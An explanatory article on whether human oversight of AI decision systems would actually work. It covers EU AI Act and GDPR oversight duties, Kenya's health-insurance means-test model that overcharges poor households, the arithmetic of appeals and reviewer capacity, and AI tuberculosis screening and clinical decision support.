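# Human oversight of AI where the overseers may be missing: how to check whether review, logs and redress would work

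## What oversight rules require and whom they rely on

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) makes people responsible for noticing an AI system's errors and acting on them. Public agencies and companies use AI to help decide who receives a benefit, a loan or a job interview, and whom the police should investigate. Many of the laws that allow these uses require that somebody be able to intervene. An overseer is any person or body that such a safeguard relies on, such as a clerk who can overrule a score, a court, an auditor or a national regulator.

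In an invented case, a widow applies to a welfare agency for a monthly cash grant. The agency's AI system estimates her income from her housing and possessions, and it recommends refusal because an old vehicle register still lists a motorcycle she sold two years ago. She is entitled to the grant, so refusing her would be a wrongful exclusion. A clerk could compare the recommendation with her application before the letter is sent. Someone at the agency could tell her that a computer scored her household, and on what grounds, so that she knows what to dispute. An appeals officer could reopen the file. An auditor reading the system's stored records could notice that hundreds of refusals rest on the same outdated register, and a regulator could order the agency to stop using it. The clerk or the appeals officer can help the widow, but other people with outdated entries probably need the auditor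 or the regulator, since many will not complain.

The clerk and the appeals officer both carry out human review, in which a person checks an individual AI output before or after it takes effect. The stored records form an audit log of what a system did, when, on what data and for which user. Redress is any way for an affected person to have a decision corrected or receive compensation. Capture occurs when an overseer serves the interests of those it should oversee. European law also distinguishes the provider, which builds or sells an AI system, from the deployer, which uses it. In the widow's case, the deployer is the welfare agency.

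People can be involved before, during or after a decision. Before it, they choose and test the system and decide what data it may use. During it, they look at an output while they can still stop it. After it, they hear appeals, read logs and bring cases. Definitions of "human oversight" differ in which of these stages they cover. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) limits the term to human judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a specific prediction or decision. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) allows for earlier and later stages. It was published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, and concentrates on the middle stage because an operator can then still intervene before any harm occurs. The later stages matter just as much for the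 widow, since she learns of the decision only when the letter arrives.

### What European law demands

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its main oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring, education and eligibility for public benefits. Annex I covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Four of the Act's articles are relevant to the widow's refusal.

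*Article 12* requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks, track the system's performance after sale and monitor its operation. For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, the article sets minimum contents for the log, including the identity of the people who verified a match. It sets no such minimum for a benefits system, so the agency's log might not show who reviewed the decision to refuse the widow benefits, or whether anyone did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* similarly argues that current logs typically hold inputs, outputs, timestamps and errors, while many serious failures come from confusion over roles and from oversight that nobody exercised.

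*Article 14*, the central provision, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or miss what the system misses, despite other evidence. For biometric identification, a stricter rule requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. This rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, although a false match can do a great deal of damage in those settings.

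In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, a formal model of liability for oversight, Bauer (2026) observes that Article 14 requires a human to be able to override the system but does not require one to be present. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, says a regulator can see only whether a company followed procedure by appointing and training somebody. That is true of an inspection of paperwork, but it is probably too pessimistic overall, since an inspector could also plant known errors and count how many the reviewers correct.

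*Article 26* turns to the deployer, which must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also:

- monitor the system, and suspend its use and alert the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk;
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise;
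- inform people that they are subject to a high-risk system that makes, or helps to make, decisions about them.

The article does not set a number of reviewers or a minimum time per case, and it expressly preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources. An agency with one reviewer for ten thousand files could therefore breach the article only by failing to provide "necessary support".

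*Article 86* gives the widow, like anyone significantly and adversely affected by a decision it covers, the right to a clear and meaningful explanation from the deployer of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers nearly all Annex III uses, subject to exceptions in EU or national law. An explanation would reveal the motorcycle but would not restore the grant, for which she needs some other route. The European consumers' organisation BEUC therefore argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must be good enough for people to use them to challenge the decision.

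One such route predates the AI Act. *Article 22* of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, lists the exceptions as express consent, necessity for a contract, and authorisation by EU or national law. Under the wording reproduced in Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*, an organisation that relies on consent or a contract must at least let the person obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision. A welfare agency is more likely to rely on legal authorisation. The authorising law must contain suitable safeguards, but the GDPR does not set the same minimum for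 those safeguards.

The GDPR describes this intervention as coming from "the controller", the organisation responsible for the data. Article 26 of the AI Act likewise requires the deployer to choose the overseer. So the person who reviews the widow's file and the person who hears her first objection may both work for the agency that refused her. They can still catch a software error, but the arrangement is weaker if the agency wants fewer people on its rolls. In that case, she depends on an outside tribunal or regulator.

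### When the duties apply

Most of these AI Act duties do not yet apply. In July 2026 the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the sections containing Articles 12, 14 and 26. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, instead of 2 August 2026, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products.

The Act applies to a system that reached the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. If the widow's agency installs its system in early 2027 and does not change the design, it could lawfully wait until 2 August 2030 to appoint a reviewer under Article 26.

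The Omnibus did not postpone the chapter containing Article 86, so on its face the right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. It is unclear how a court would treat a request made before December 2027.

### The same idea outside Europe

Countries outside the EU have also adopted versions of these duties. Green found that Argentina, Kenya, Mauritius and South Africa prohibit solely automated decisions by default, much as the GDPR does. Brazil, Uganda and Bahrain permit such decisions but protect the people subject to them. More recently, South Korea and Vietnam have adopted AI laws that provide for human oversight, and a right to human review has been proposed in Malaysia.

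A parliament can copy Article 22 into its own law in one paragraph, but that paragraph helps the widow only if her agency employs somebody to receive her request, that person can see the data behind the score, and a regulator or court will act if the agency ignores her. Adopting the text does not create these conditions, which depend on the country's budgets, staffing and politics.

### Four ways an overseer can be missing

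An overseer can be missing even when the law names one and the organisation has filled in the form. It happens in four ways:

- The overseer is not in post. The Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows that member states had to designate national authorities by 2 August 2025; a year later the Omnibus gave the delay in setting them up as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties.
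- The overseer lacks time or skill. The EDPS cites the Boeing 737 MAX, whose pilots struggled to override an automatic stabiliser control after inadequate training.
- The overseer lacks authority. When the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise British school grades in 2020, its external advisory group, the EDPS reports, had no power to alter how the algorithm was applied.
- The overseer serves the party it should oversee. An auditor whom the software vendor selects and pays, and who hopes for next year's contract, would be an example.

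The four are worth keeping apart because the remedy for one does nothing for another. Extra training would not have helped Ofqual's advisers. A larger budget does not make a regulator independent if its minister can dismiss it for an unwelcome finding. Documents tend to show only whether a post exists. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes companies that point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight, when the evidence should include a named reviewer, that person's decision authority and the events that trigger an intervention.

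### Green's survey

Green cites a paper by Bainbridge that, as early as 1983, called human supervision of automated systems "an impossible task". Green's article compares the wording of oversight policies with that research and with later experiments. It covers 41 documents on human oversight of government algorithms: 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of policy guidance, and ten documents on two kinds of disputed American risk-assessment tool, used in criminal justice and in child welfare. Twenty of the 41 restrict decisions made solely by automated means, fourteen stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven demand "meaningful" human input. In those seven, "meaningful" broadly means that reviewers can disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information themselves, but none of them defines the word precisely.

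Green first finds that the evidence does not support any of these approaches. A restriction on "solely" automated decisions is easy to satisfy by having a person approve everything, although European data protection authorities have said in guidance that a token gesture does not count. A right to human intervention after the fact puts the burden on people already harmed, many of whom lack the means or knowledge to exercise that right. Most of the research Green reviews, including experiments on automation bias, suggests that officials with real discretion are poor at telling good algorithmic advice from bad. Green notes an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff using a child welfare tool overrode many of its errors.

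The second finding is that if people cannot reliably catch an algorithm's errors, a promise of human oversight makes a faulty system look safe and shifts blame from the institution that adopted it to the person at the screen. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed a "horrible investigation" and said that the technology had not failed. Green assigns more of the responsibility to the chief and the vendors, who had chosen to use it. Courts have also relied on the promise of human oversight. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided that they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that a score is useless if it changes no sentences, and that judges should not see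 a score the court does not trust.

The second finding depends heavily on the first. If reviewers in some setting did catch most errors, the reassurance would be partly justified, though Green thinks the shift of blame would still do harm. The counts cover the documents Green's searches found, a quarter of which are about American tools, so they don't show how common each approach is worldwide.

Green mainly asks what people can do once they have an algorithm's output in front of them. In many welfare offices and police forces, an earlier question is whether anyone is there to review the output, and whether there is a working tribunal or regulator to back them up. The same question affects Green's own remedy, which would require agencies to justify an algorithm publicly before using it, because somebody independent has to read the justification.

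### Why regulators require oversight all the same

Regulators know much of this. Article 14 names automation bias, and the EDPS states that adding a human does not by itself improve outcomes and should not be used to deflect accountability. The EDPS calls oversight "meaningful" when a person's active involvement improves the quality of the system's decisions and is more than a formality. It calls oversight "effective" when that involvement tangibly improves outcomes, by preventing or reducing harm, promoting fairness and making decisions more reliable and accountable. To meet either definition, an agency has to show that decisions are better with its reviewers than without them, which a list of the reviewers' qualifications cannot do.

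One argument for requiring human oversight is that AI systems encounter situations their designers did not foresee. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare system that encounters conflicting income records or undocumented hardship, and argues that it should alert a person and, where necessary, hand the case over. A competent official who has the file may handle such a case well when a fixed rule would not. Article 14 of the AI Act directs oversight in particular at risks that persist after the Act's other requirements have been applied, so human review is meant to supplement sound data and testing rather than replace them.

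Green does not want governments to replace human oversight with autonomous algorithmic judgments either. The disagreement is over how much a legislature may assume about the reviewer when it permits the system. A bill of sale for the motorcycle would settle the widow's case. A clerk with twenty minutes for her file and the power to change the result would therefore be useful to her, but one who has to clear several hundred files by evening will probably never see the bill of sale.

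## Tracing each safeguard to the person who must act

To correct an AI system's error, somebody must notice it, somebody must decide that it is an error, and somebody must carry out the correction. In the widow's case, these could be three people. She notices the refusal, an appeals officer rules in her favour, and a clerk in the payments office restores the grant. If the clerk never opens the officer's message, the widow has won her appeal but still has no money. Anyone checking a safeguard should therefore begin by writing down who does each job and what happens to the affected person if any of these people does nothing.

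The original decision usually stands until somebody changes it, so delay hurts the applicant more than the agency. A legislature can reverse this, for instance by making appeals succeed automatically if nobody answers them within thirty days.

Kenya's public health insurance is a good system to trace because it sets charges for millions of households and journalists have documented it unusually well.

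### How Kenya predicts a household's income

The Social Health Authority replaced the National Hospital Insurance Fund as Kenya's public insurer in October 2024. Employers deduct 2.75% of salaried workers' gross pay, according to Africa Check's *Kenya* (2026). But The Elephant, a Kenyan publication, reports that 83% of the workforce is informal and has no reliable income records. For these households the Authority uses a proxy means test, which estimates income from visible facts such as housing and possessions. The Social Health Insurance Regulations (Government of Kenya, 2024) set their contribution at 2.75% of the estimated income, with a minimum of KSh300 (about $2.30) a month, payable annually. The same test identifies the poorest households, whose contributions the state must pay. If the test overestimates a family's income, the family may therefore pay more or miss out on a full subsidy.

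The regulations include the formula, which adds up weighted facts about a household and its members to predict the logarithm of its income per person. They do not list the facts or the weights. Brian Lishenga, who chairs an association of private hospitals, told reporters that the formula "could as well have been written in ancient Egyptian".

The reporters, from the Kenyan newsroom Africa Uncensored, worked with The Guardian and the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, whose *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026) summarises the investigation. They found that the model uses 43 facts about each household, such as the roof material and whether the household owns a radio. It is a linear regression with separate weights for urban and rural homes, trained on a 2021 government survey that recorded what about 17,000 households consumed. The regression finds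 the weights that best predict consumption from the 43 facts, and the Authority applies them to each new household's answers.

Such a model tends to overestimate the incomes of the poor. Suppose two families give identical answers, but one lives on half as much as the other because its harvest failed. The regression can only predict an average for families with those answers, which is too high for the poorer family and too low for the richer one. Most of the poorest households in a country are poorer than the average family that gives the same answers.

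The size of the error depends on R-squared, the share of the variation in consumption that the 43 facts explain. Lighthouse Reports put it at 0.66 for urban households and 0.46 for rural ones. In a linear regression, a household's predicted distance from the average is typically its true distance multiplied by R-squared. As a rough illustration, suppose 0.46 applies to the logarithm of consumption, which the model predicts. A rural household living on half the typical amount would then get a prediction of about 73% of the typical amount (0.5 to the power 0.46), and its premium would be about 45% too high.

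Individual errors can be much larger. The survey includes an elderly farmer and his wife in Murang'a County who sometimes skip meals. The reporters' version of the model overestimated their income, partly because they had a covered toilet and a radio and the farmer had completed a year of vocational school. Based on that estimate, they would pay more than 2.5 times the correct premium.

### Leaving the correction to the overcharged

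The system's designers knew about this problem. David Khaoya, a health economist, worked on the early design for Palladium, a consultancy that advised the Ministry of Health with American aid money. He told Mukami, Kirigia and colleagues, who reported the story, that the designers could classify poor households correctly and undercharge some rich ones, or classify rich households correctly and overcharge more of the poor. The government chose the second option. Khaoya reasoned that a rich person who pays too little "will never own up", while a poor person who pays too much can appeal, and he expected the poor to have an incentive to do so.

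This argument has some merit, because a household knows more about its own income than the Authority does, and only an overcharged household has a reason to share what it knows. But to recognise an overcharge, a household has to know that the premium is 2.75% of a predicted income. It can then work out that a charge of KSh650 a month implies an income of about KSh23,600, and compare that with what it earns. The regulations entitle contributors to a statement of account, but the contents they list do not include the predicted income or the answers used to predict it. Green's objection to rights that people must exercise after they are harmed also applies here.

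The Authority also had warnings before the launch. A few weeks before a planned start in July 2024, Kenya's parliament recorded stakeholders' concerns that the Authority had not yet carried out any means testing or procured its digital platform. IDinsight, a data consultancy, examined the model and called it "inequitable, particularly for low-income households". The consultants said the training survey included too few very poor households and was out of date after several economic shocks. Because no newer national data existed, they recommended adjusting the model and creating a way for people to contest its predictions. Days before the October launch, they estimated that their adjustments would improve predictions for low-income households by 7%, but said they could not guarantee that the model would improve overall.

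IDinsight had noticed the error but could not correct it. According to its report, that was up to the Authority's employees and Safaricom, a telecommunications company. Neither organisation answered the reporters' questions about whether they had installed the changes. In November 2025 the Authority told the reporters it was still using the original model. In May 2026 it said it had used outside experts' reports to improve the tool, according to People Daily's *SHA defends AI means testing system after exposé* (2026). Health experts quoted in Nation's *The good, the bad and SHA* said the Authority had stopped using the official formula altogether. These accounts are hard to reconcile, and a household has no obvious way to find out which model produced its premium.

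### How many households the model overcharges

The reporters could test the model because Kenya's Ombudsman intervened. In August 2025 Africa Uncensored asked the Authority for the formula, variables and weights. The Authority did not acknowledge the request, so the newsroom complained to the Ombudsman, who ordered a response. In November the Authority sent a ten-page document that identified the survey and variables but left out the weights.

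The reporters then estimated the weights themselves by fitting the regression to 80% of the households in the same survey. They compared its predictions with actual consumption in the other 20%. The predictions were right for 16% of the poorest households and too high for 80%. They were too low for more than 60% of the wealthiest. The model placed 39% of the poorest two-fifths of households above that group.

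They also tested IDinsight's proposed changes, which sorted households into income tiers and then into narrower bands. The original model put 54% of low-income households in the correct band and the revised one put 47%, so the failure to install the changes may not have harmed anybody. But the test used the 2021 survey, while IDinsight had collected newer data of its own, and the changes might have done better on current households.

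Academics at three universities reviewed the replication, and its main result agrees with what statisticians would expect from a regression. The exact percentages are less certain, because the Authority may have calibrated its model in undisclosed ways and people may answer a registration form differently than they would answer a surveyor. The reporters also did not compare the model with alternatives. *Social protection in Kenya*, a working paper on a means test for the health ministry, reports that its version missed 25.9% of the poorest 40%. That is better than 39%, but still about a quarter of the people the test is meant to find.

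The Authority defended itself in May 2026 by saying that 92% of informal households are assessed at KSh850 a month or less and that the state pays the premiums of the poorest, according to Bosire in *SHA defends Means Testing Model amid scrutiny over health contributions*. Mzalendo (2026), which monitors Kenya's parliament, cites a report that the government spent KSh3.56 billion on these premiums in one financial year. The Authority also pointed out that the old insurer charged informal workers a flat KSh500 a month, which is 5% of an income of KSh10,000.

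The criticism of the flat fee is fair, but the 92% does not show that the assessments are accurate. A household that earns KSh10,000 a month should pay the KSh300 minimum. If the model predicts KSh23,600, the household pays KSh650, which is more than the old fee, and the Authority counts it among the 92%. This may be common. A community health promoter who registers people in a poor part of Nairobi told the reporters that most of them get a premium of KSh650. To answer the reporters, the Authority would need to carefully measure the incomes of a sample of registered households and publish how far off its predictions were.

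### Who has to act when a premium is wrong

Kenya has several safeguards that could correct a premium or the model behind it. The table traces each of them.

| Safeguard | Who must notice | Who must decide | Who must carry it out | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal by phone | The household | The Authority | The Authority | The premium stands |
| Dispute tribunal | The household, within 30 days | Tribunal members | The Authority | The premium stands |
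| Periodic review | The Authority | The Authority | The Authority | The old estimate stays in use |
| Consultants' report | IDinsight | The ministry and the Authority | The Authority and Safaricom | The original model stays in use |
| Information request | Anyone who asks | The Authority, then the Ombudsman | The Authority | The details stay secret |

"The Authority" is too vague for the finished table. An official or auditor should replace it with a job title in every cell and ask for the last case in which the person in that job changed something.

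K24 Digital's *How to appeal SHA contributions using your phone* explains that a member dials a short code, enters a national identity number and selects "Contributions Appeal". Florence Atieno, who lives in a poor neighbourhood of Nairobi, had struggled to pay her premium while pregnant and hoped this automated line would lower it, but she received a refusal without a reason. One case cannot show how often this happens, but it raises the question of whether a person read her appeal.

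The regulations offer her little help. They require the Authority to review assessments "from time to time", but set no deadline for a review and give households no right to demand one. The tribunal's rules offer more. Under Kenya Law's *The Social Health Insurance (Tribunal Procedure) Rules* (2024), it must decide within six months and give reasons, and it can issue interim orders. But the household has to file a signed affidavit and prove its case, and the main registry is in Nairobi. It is also unclear whether the tribunal has any members. Kenyans.co.ke's *Private Hospitals Push for Tribunal as Health Ministry Faces Heat* reported that Lishenga had urged Deborah Barasa, then the health minister, to establish it. Anyone relying on the tribunal now should check whether members have been appointed and how many premium disputes they have decided.

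The Authority collects the premiums, hears the first appeal and must carry out any correction. One engineer told the reporters that the government had asked whether the model could have "a higher yield". But the Authority gains nothing from a premium a household cannot pay, so it has some reason to fix the worst overcharges.

Inaction can harm the household. Peris Nduta, who washed clothes for a living, broke her leg and needed an operation. The hospital told her to pay KSh7,800, a full year's premium. Her friends raised less than half of it, and the hospital sent her home, then operated a week later. She has not been able to afford further payments or aftercare. A tribunal ruling six months later would have been too late for the operation.

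Africa Check reports that at the end of March 2026 the Authority had 16.81 million principal members (people registered in their own right, not as dependants) but only 4.78 million active contributors. Overcharging probably explains only part of the gap, because some people cannot afford even a correct premium and others may not want the insurance. But a payment record does not distinguish these people from an overcharged household that gave up, and the Authority will not hear from that household if it waits for appeals.

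### Multiplying the steps

The share of errors that an appeals system corrects is the product of five chances:

share corrected = notice × complaint × hearing × right outcome × execution

Each chance is conditional on the step before it. For example, the chance of a hearing is the share of complaints, not of all errors, that somebody considers. The table uses invented rates to show what happens to 10,000 wrong decisions in an appeals system.

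| Step | Chance | Errors still on course for correction |
|---|---|---|
| The person notices the error | 0.8 | 8,000 |
| The person complains | 0.3 | 2,400 |
| Somebody hears the complaint | 0.6 | 1,440 |
| The hearing reaches the right outcome | 0.5 | 720 |
| Somebody carries out the decision | 0.8 | 576 |

The system corrects 576 errors, or about 5.8%, although none of the five rates looks disastrous. An agency could truthfully report that half of the wrongly treated people whose appeals it hears win.

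The calculation also helps to decide what to fix. If everybody noticed the error, the number of corrected errors would rise only to 720. If everybody who noticed also complained, it would rise to 1,920. Even if appeals officers heard every complaint, decided it correctly and carried out every decision, they would correct only 2,400 errors, because the other 7,600 people never complained. The step with the lowest rate offers the largest possible gain, though another step may be cheaper to improve.

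Khaoya's reasoning holds only if most of these rates are very high. Even if every rate were 90%, the system would correct only 59% of errors. The rates for Kenya are unknown, and the Authority's defence, as Bosire reports it, includes no count of appeals or of reduced premiums. Appeal records, such as those on refused social grants in South Africa, can help estimate the later rates but not the first two, because they leave out people who never complained. To estimate those two, somebody has to survey the people the system assessed, whether or not they complained.

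The rates should also come from the same group of people. If most appeals come from households helped by a lawyer, their success rate is a poor guide to how a farmer in Murang'a would do alone. And an agency should count a correction only if it arrives in time to be useful.

### When two safeguards share a fault

Agencies often respond to a weak safeguard by adding another. How much this helps depends on how many errors the second catches that the first misses. The share of errors caught by at least one safeguard is the sum of their individual shares minus the share that both catch.

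Suppose a clerk and an auditor each catch half of 10,000 errors. If their successes are independent, the clerk catches 5,000 and the auditor catches half of the rest, so together they catch 75%. But if both check against the same database, and it is wrong for half of these cases, they miss the same 5,000 errors and together catch only 50%. In the widow's case, an appeals officer who consults the old vehicle register will find the same motorcycle that the AI system found.

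To find out how often both safeguards would miss the same error, an agency can put a sample of known errors through each safeguard separately and count the errors that both miss. Multiplying the two miss rates gives the joint rate only if the safeguards are independent, which the agency should not assume when both use the same data, software or staff.

The reporters' own audit has a weakness of this kind. They trained and tested the model on separate groups of households from the same 2021 survey, so the test could not reveal errors caused by later changes in Kenyans' circumstances. Ombudsmen and journalists can partly substitute for missing overseers, but they may also depend on the agency's data.

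Kenya's phone appeal could have a similar problem. The Authority told the reporters that it tries to fill in answers from government databases rather than rely on what people enter. This may reduce misreporting, but a review that uses the same databases and the same formula will produce the same premium. Even fully accurate answers would not help the farmer in Murang'a, since he does have a radio and a covered toilet. His reviewer would need other evidence, such as what he earned from his last harvest, and the power to set a premium that differs from the formula's.

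## Checking reviewers' numbers, time, skill and authority

To correct the widow's refusal, a reviewer needs time to open her file, enough knowledge to doubt the vehicle register, and permission to change the result. An assessor can check most of this before looking at any decisions, and it makes sense to do so, because studying how well reviewers judge cases is of little use if the agency has given five people the work of 34.

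### Counting the hours

Suppose an agency's AI system flags 200,000 cases a year for human review and a proper review takes 15 minutes. All the figures in this example are invented.

reviewers needed = cases × minutes per case ÷ (60 × hours each reviewer works on cases)

Reviewing 200,000 cases for 15 minutes each takes 50,000 hours. If each reviewer spends 1,500 hours a year on cases, after leave, training and meetings, the agency needs 34 reviewers. Five reviewers would have 7,500 hours between them, which is 2.25 minutes per case. Or they could spend the full 15 minutes on 30,000 cases and leave 170,000 unread.

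It is better to get the 15-minute figure by timing a few experienced clerks as they decide a sample of cases without seeing the AI's recommendation than by using the agency's own target. Annual totals also hide busy periods. If half of the cases arrive in two months, the agency needs 100 reviewers in those months, not 34.

The assessor can then compare the time available with the time reviewers actually spend. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) recommends that organisations set minimum review budgets for safety-critical decisions and track the mean review time per case. It is better to ask for the full distribution of review times, because the mean can hide rushed reviews. A reviewer who closes nine cases in 20 seconds each and spends two hours on the tenth averages about 12 minutes per case.

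Reviewers may also rush even when they are allotted enough hours. Spatola (2026) argues in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that speed targets make it sensible for an individual to accept the system's answer. Spatola, a social psychologist, also reports research in which people given direct answers by an AI system came to rely on it more over time, and then missed even obvious errors. A team that reviews carefully in its first month may therefore no longer do so a year later.

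### Whether checking cancels out the savings

Agencies often buy AI to save labour, but reviewing its output uses up some of the labour saved. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) argue that saving labour and reviewing output are incompatible aims for general-purpose AI. They use the term to mean large language models, which will attempt almost any task a user can describe in words.

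Relins and Birks compare language models with older, narrower tools. A narrow tool gives a police officer a score with a known error rate, and the officer adds information that the tool lacks. A language model writes the analysis that the officer would otherwise have written. To find out whether its summary of a case file omits something important, the officer has to read the file, which is the work the model was supposed to save. Relins and Birks conclude that language models can deliver the promised automation only to the extent that people relax their oversight. They want police forces to pause operational use of the models until researchers have developed ways to evaluate them in particular policing tasks.

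This seems right for summaries of long files. If a file takes two hours to read and its summary takes half an hour to write, an officer who still reads everything saves at most half an hour. But some outputs are much quicker to check than to produce. If a model searches 400 pages for a hospital admission and links to the page that records it, an officer can confirm the entry in seconds. Confirming that the file records no admission would take far longer. So for each task, the assessor should ask how a reviewer would find an error and how long that would take.

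Another reply to Relins and Birks is that reviewers do not have to check every case. Suppose 20,000 of the 200,000 flagged cases are wrong. If the five reviewers pick 30,000 cases at random, they will see about 3,000 of the errors. If the agency instead uses triage to send them 30,000 cases with conflicting records or unusually large losses, and these contain half of the errors, they will see 10,000.

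It also leaves 10,000 wrongly treated people without any review, and the widow could easily be one of them. Her records don't conflict, because the only register the system consults still lists the motorcycle. The agency should therefore reserve some review hours for random checks. Reviewing 1,000 random cases takes 250 hours and is enough to estimate an error rate of 10% to within about two percentage points. If reviewers find that the register is outdated, the agency can correct it and rerun every affected case.

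Triage also creates a legal risk, because a refusal that nobody looks at before it takes effect may count as a solely automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. An agency that reviews 15% of its cases should not tell the other applicants that a person checked theirs.

### Tuberculosis screening without radiologists

Hiring more reviewers is not always possible. Screening for tuberculosis often relies on chest X-rays, but many of the places with the most tuberculosis have few people trained to read X-rays, so in 2021 the World Health Organization accepted software as a substitute for the human reader.

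WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale* says that trained people to read X-rays for tuberculosis are scarce, and that their accuracy varies considerably, both between readers and when the same person rereads an image. The software gives each X-ray a score, and the screening programme sends people who score above a chosen threshold for further tests. WHO's expert group looked at three independent evaluations of three commercial products. Each product's threshold was the score at which it detected 90% of people with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis (90% sensitivity). The group looked at specificity, the share of people without tuberculosis whom the software correctly cleared. The results for software and human readers overlapped so much that the group saw little difference between them.

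The group thought the comparison might even be unfair to the software, because in many clinics a general practitioner reads the X-rays and may be less skilled than the readers in the evaluations. More generally, where overseers may be missing, the relevant comparison is with whoever would actually do the job, if anyone would.

WHO nevertheless made the recommendation conditional, limited it to people aged 15 and over, and rated the certainty of the evidence as low. The software also could not detect lung diseases other than tuberculosis, which a radiologist might notice. A missed case is more dangerous than a false alarm, because a false alarm leads to a confirmatory test before any treatment, while the X-ray of a missed case may never get a second look.

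WHO has since kept the recommendation and approved more products. In a WHO announcement reposted by EATG, a European HIV patients' group, *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025) says that six products met WHO's standards after independent testing. WHO still does not recommend the software for children under 15.

A product's results also depend on the threshold chosen. *Beyond overall accuracy* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence and describes a South African comparison of 12 products. With a threshold of 0.5 for every product, sensitivity ranged from below 50% to 89.1%. When the researchers set each product's threshold to detect about 90% of cases, specificity ranged from 32.5% to 67.7%.

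Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 people, 200 of whom have tuberculosis. With 90% sensitivity, every product finds 180 of the cases, but the most specific product also sends about 3,200 healthy people for a confirmatory test, and the least specific sends about 6,600. A programme that can't afford that many tests may raise the threshold and miss more patients. For a project in the Philippines, Chen and colleagues estimated that raising it from 0.5 to 0.68 increased the share of tests saved from 24.9% to 41.9% and the share of cases missed from 4.4% to 10.0%. Those estimates are rough because the project did not test most of the people the software cleared.

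Error rates also differ between groups of patients. In a Zambian study, the software detected 90% of tuberculosis cases among people without HIV but 82% among people with it. In the South African comparison, one product correctly cleared 87.3% of people who had never had tuberculosis but only 37.3% of those who had had it before, probably because old scars look like active disease.

A software update can change these results without anyone at the clinic noticing. After one product's update, the median score rose from 0.35 to 0.61. Keeping the old threshold would have cut specificity from 45.8% to 23.1% and led to many more unnecessary tests. The programme no longer needs a radiologist for each image, but it does need someone who can choose a threshold, test it on local patients and repeat the test after every update. One such person can serve many clinics, so the post is easier to fill than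 hundreds of radiologists' posts, but a health ministry can easily forget to create it. The ministry also needs suitable equipment. *Bridging the analog divide* notes that printed X-ray films remain common in many poorer settings, while most of this software reads only digital files.

### Penda Health: AI that checks the clinician

Kenya also has too few doctors. Clinical officers, who complete three years of study and a one-year internship, provide much of its primary care, often without a senior colleague to consult. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, reversed the usual form of oversight by having an AI system check clinicians' work.

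Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the clinician's notes to a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, at several points in a visit. A green tick means the model flagged no problems. A yellow bell marks advice that the clinician can ignore. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it but can still continue without changing anything. Penda spent months adjusting what triggered a red alert, because clinicians start to ignore alerts that appear too often. An agency with five reviewers might use this kind of triage, although here the AI determines when to interrupt a person who is already handling the case.

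*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on 39,849 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians at each clinic access to the tool. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used it. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer diagnostic error per 18 visits and one fewer treatment error per 14.

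These gains came partly from Penda's efforts to get clinicians to act on the alerts. In the first month, clinicians with the tool left serious (red) alerts unresolved almost as often as colleagues without it, whose alerts the system recorded but did not show. Penda then made the tool faster, trained a respected colleague at each clinic to promote it, coached clinicians individually and told them how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to about 20% among clinicians with the tool, and stayed around 40% among the others. An agency that copies the software without the coaching would probably see smaller benefits.

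OpenAI, which supplies the model, funded the study and took part in the analysis. The physicians judged written records, so fuller notes may account for some of the improvement, and they agreed only moderately on what counted as an error. Among patients who answered a follow-up call, 3.8% of those treated with the tool and 4.3% of the others did not feel better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Physicians still found a treatment error in about a third of the visits where the model's final rating of the treatment was green.

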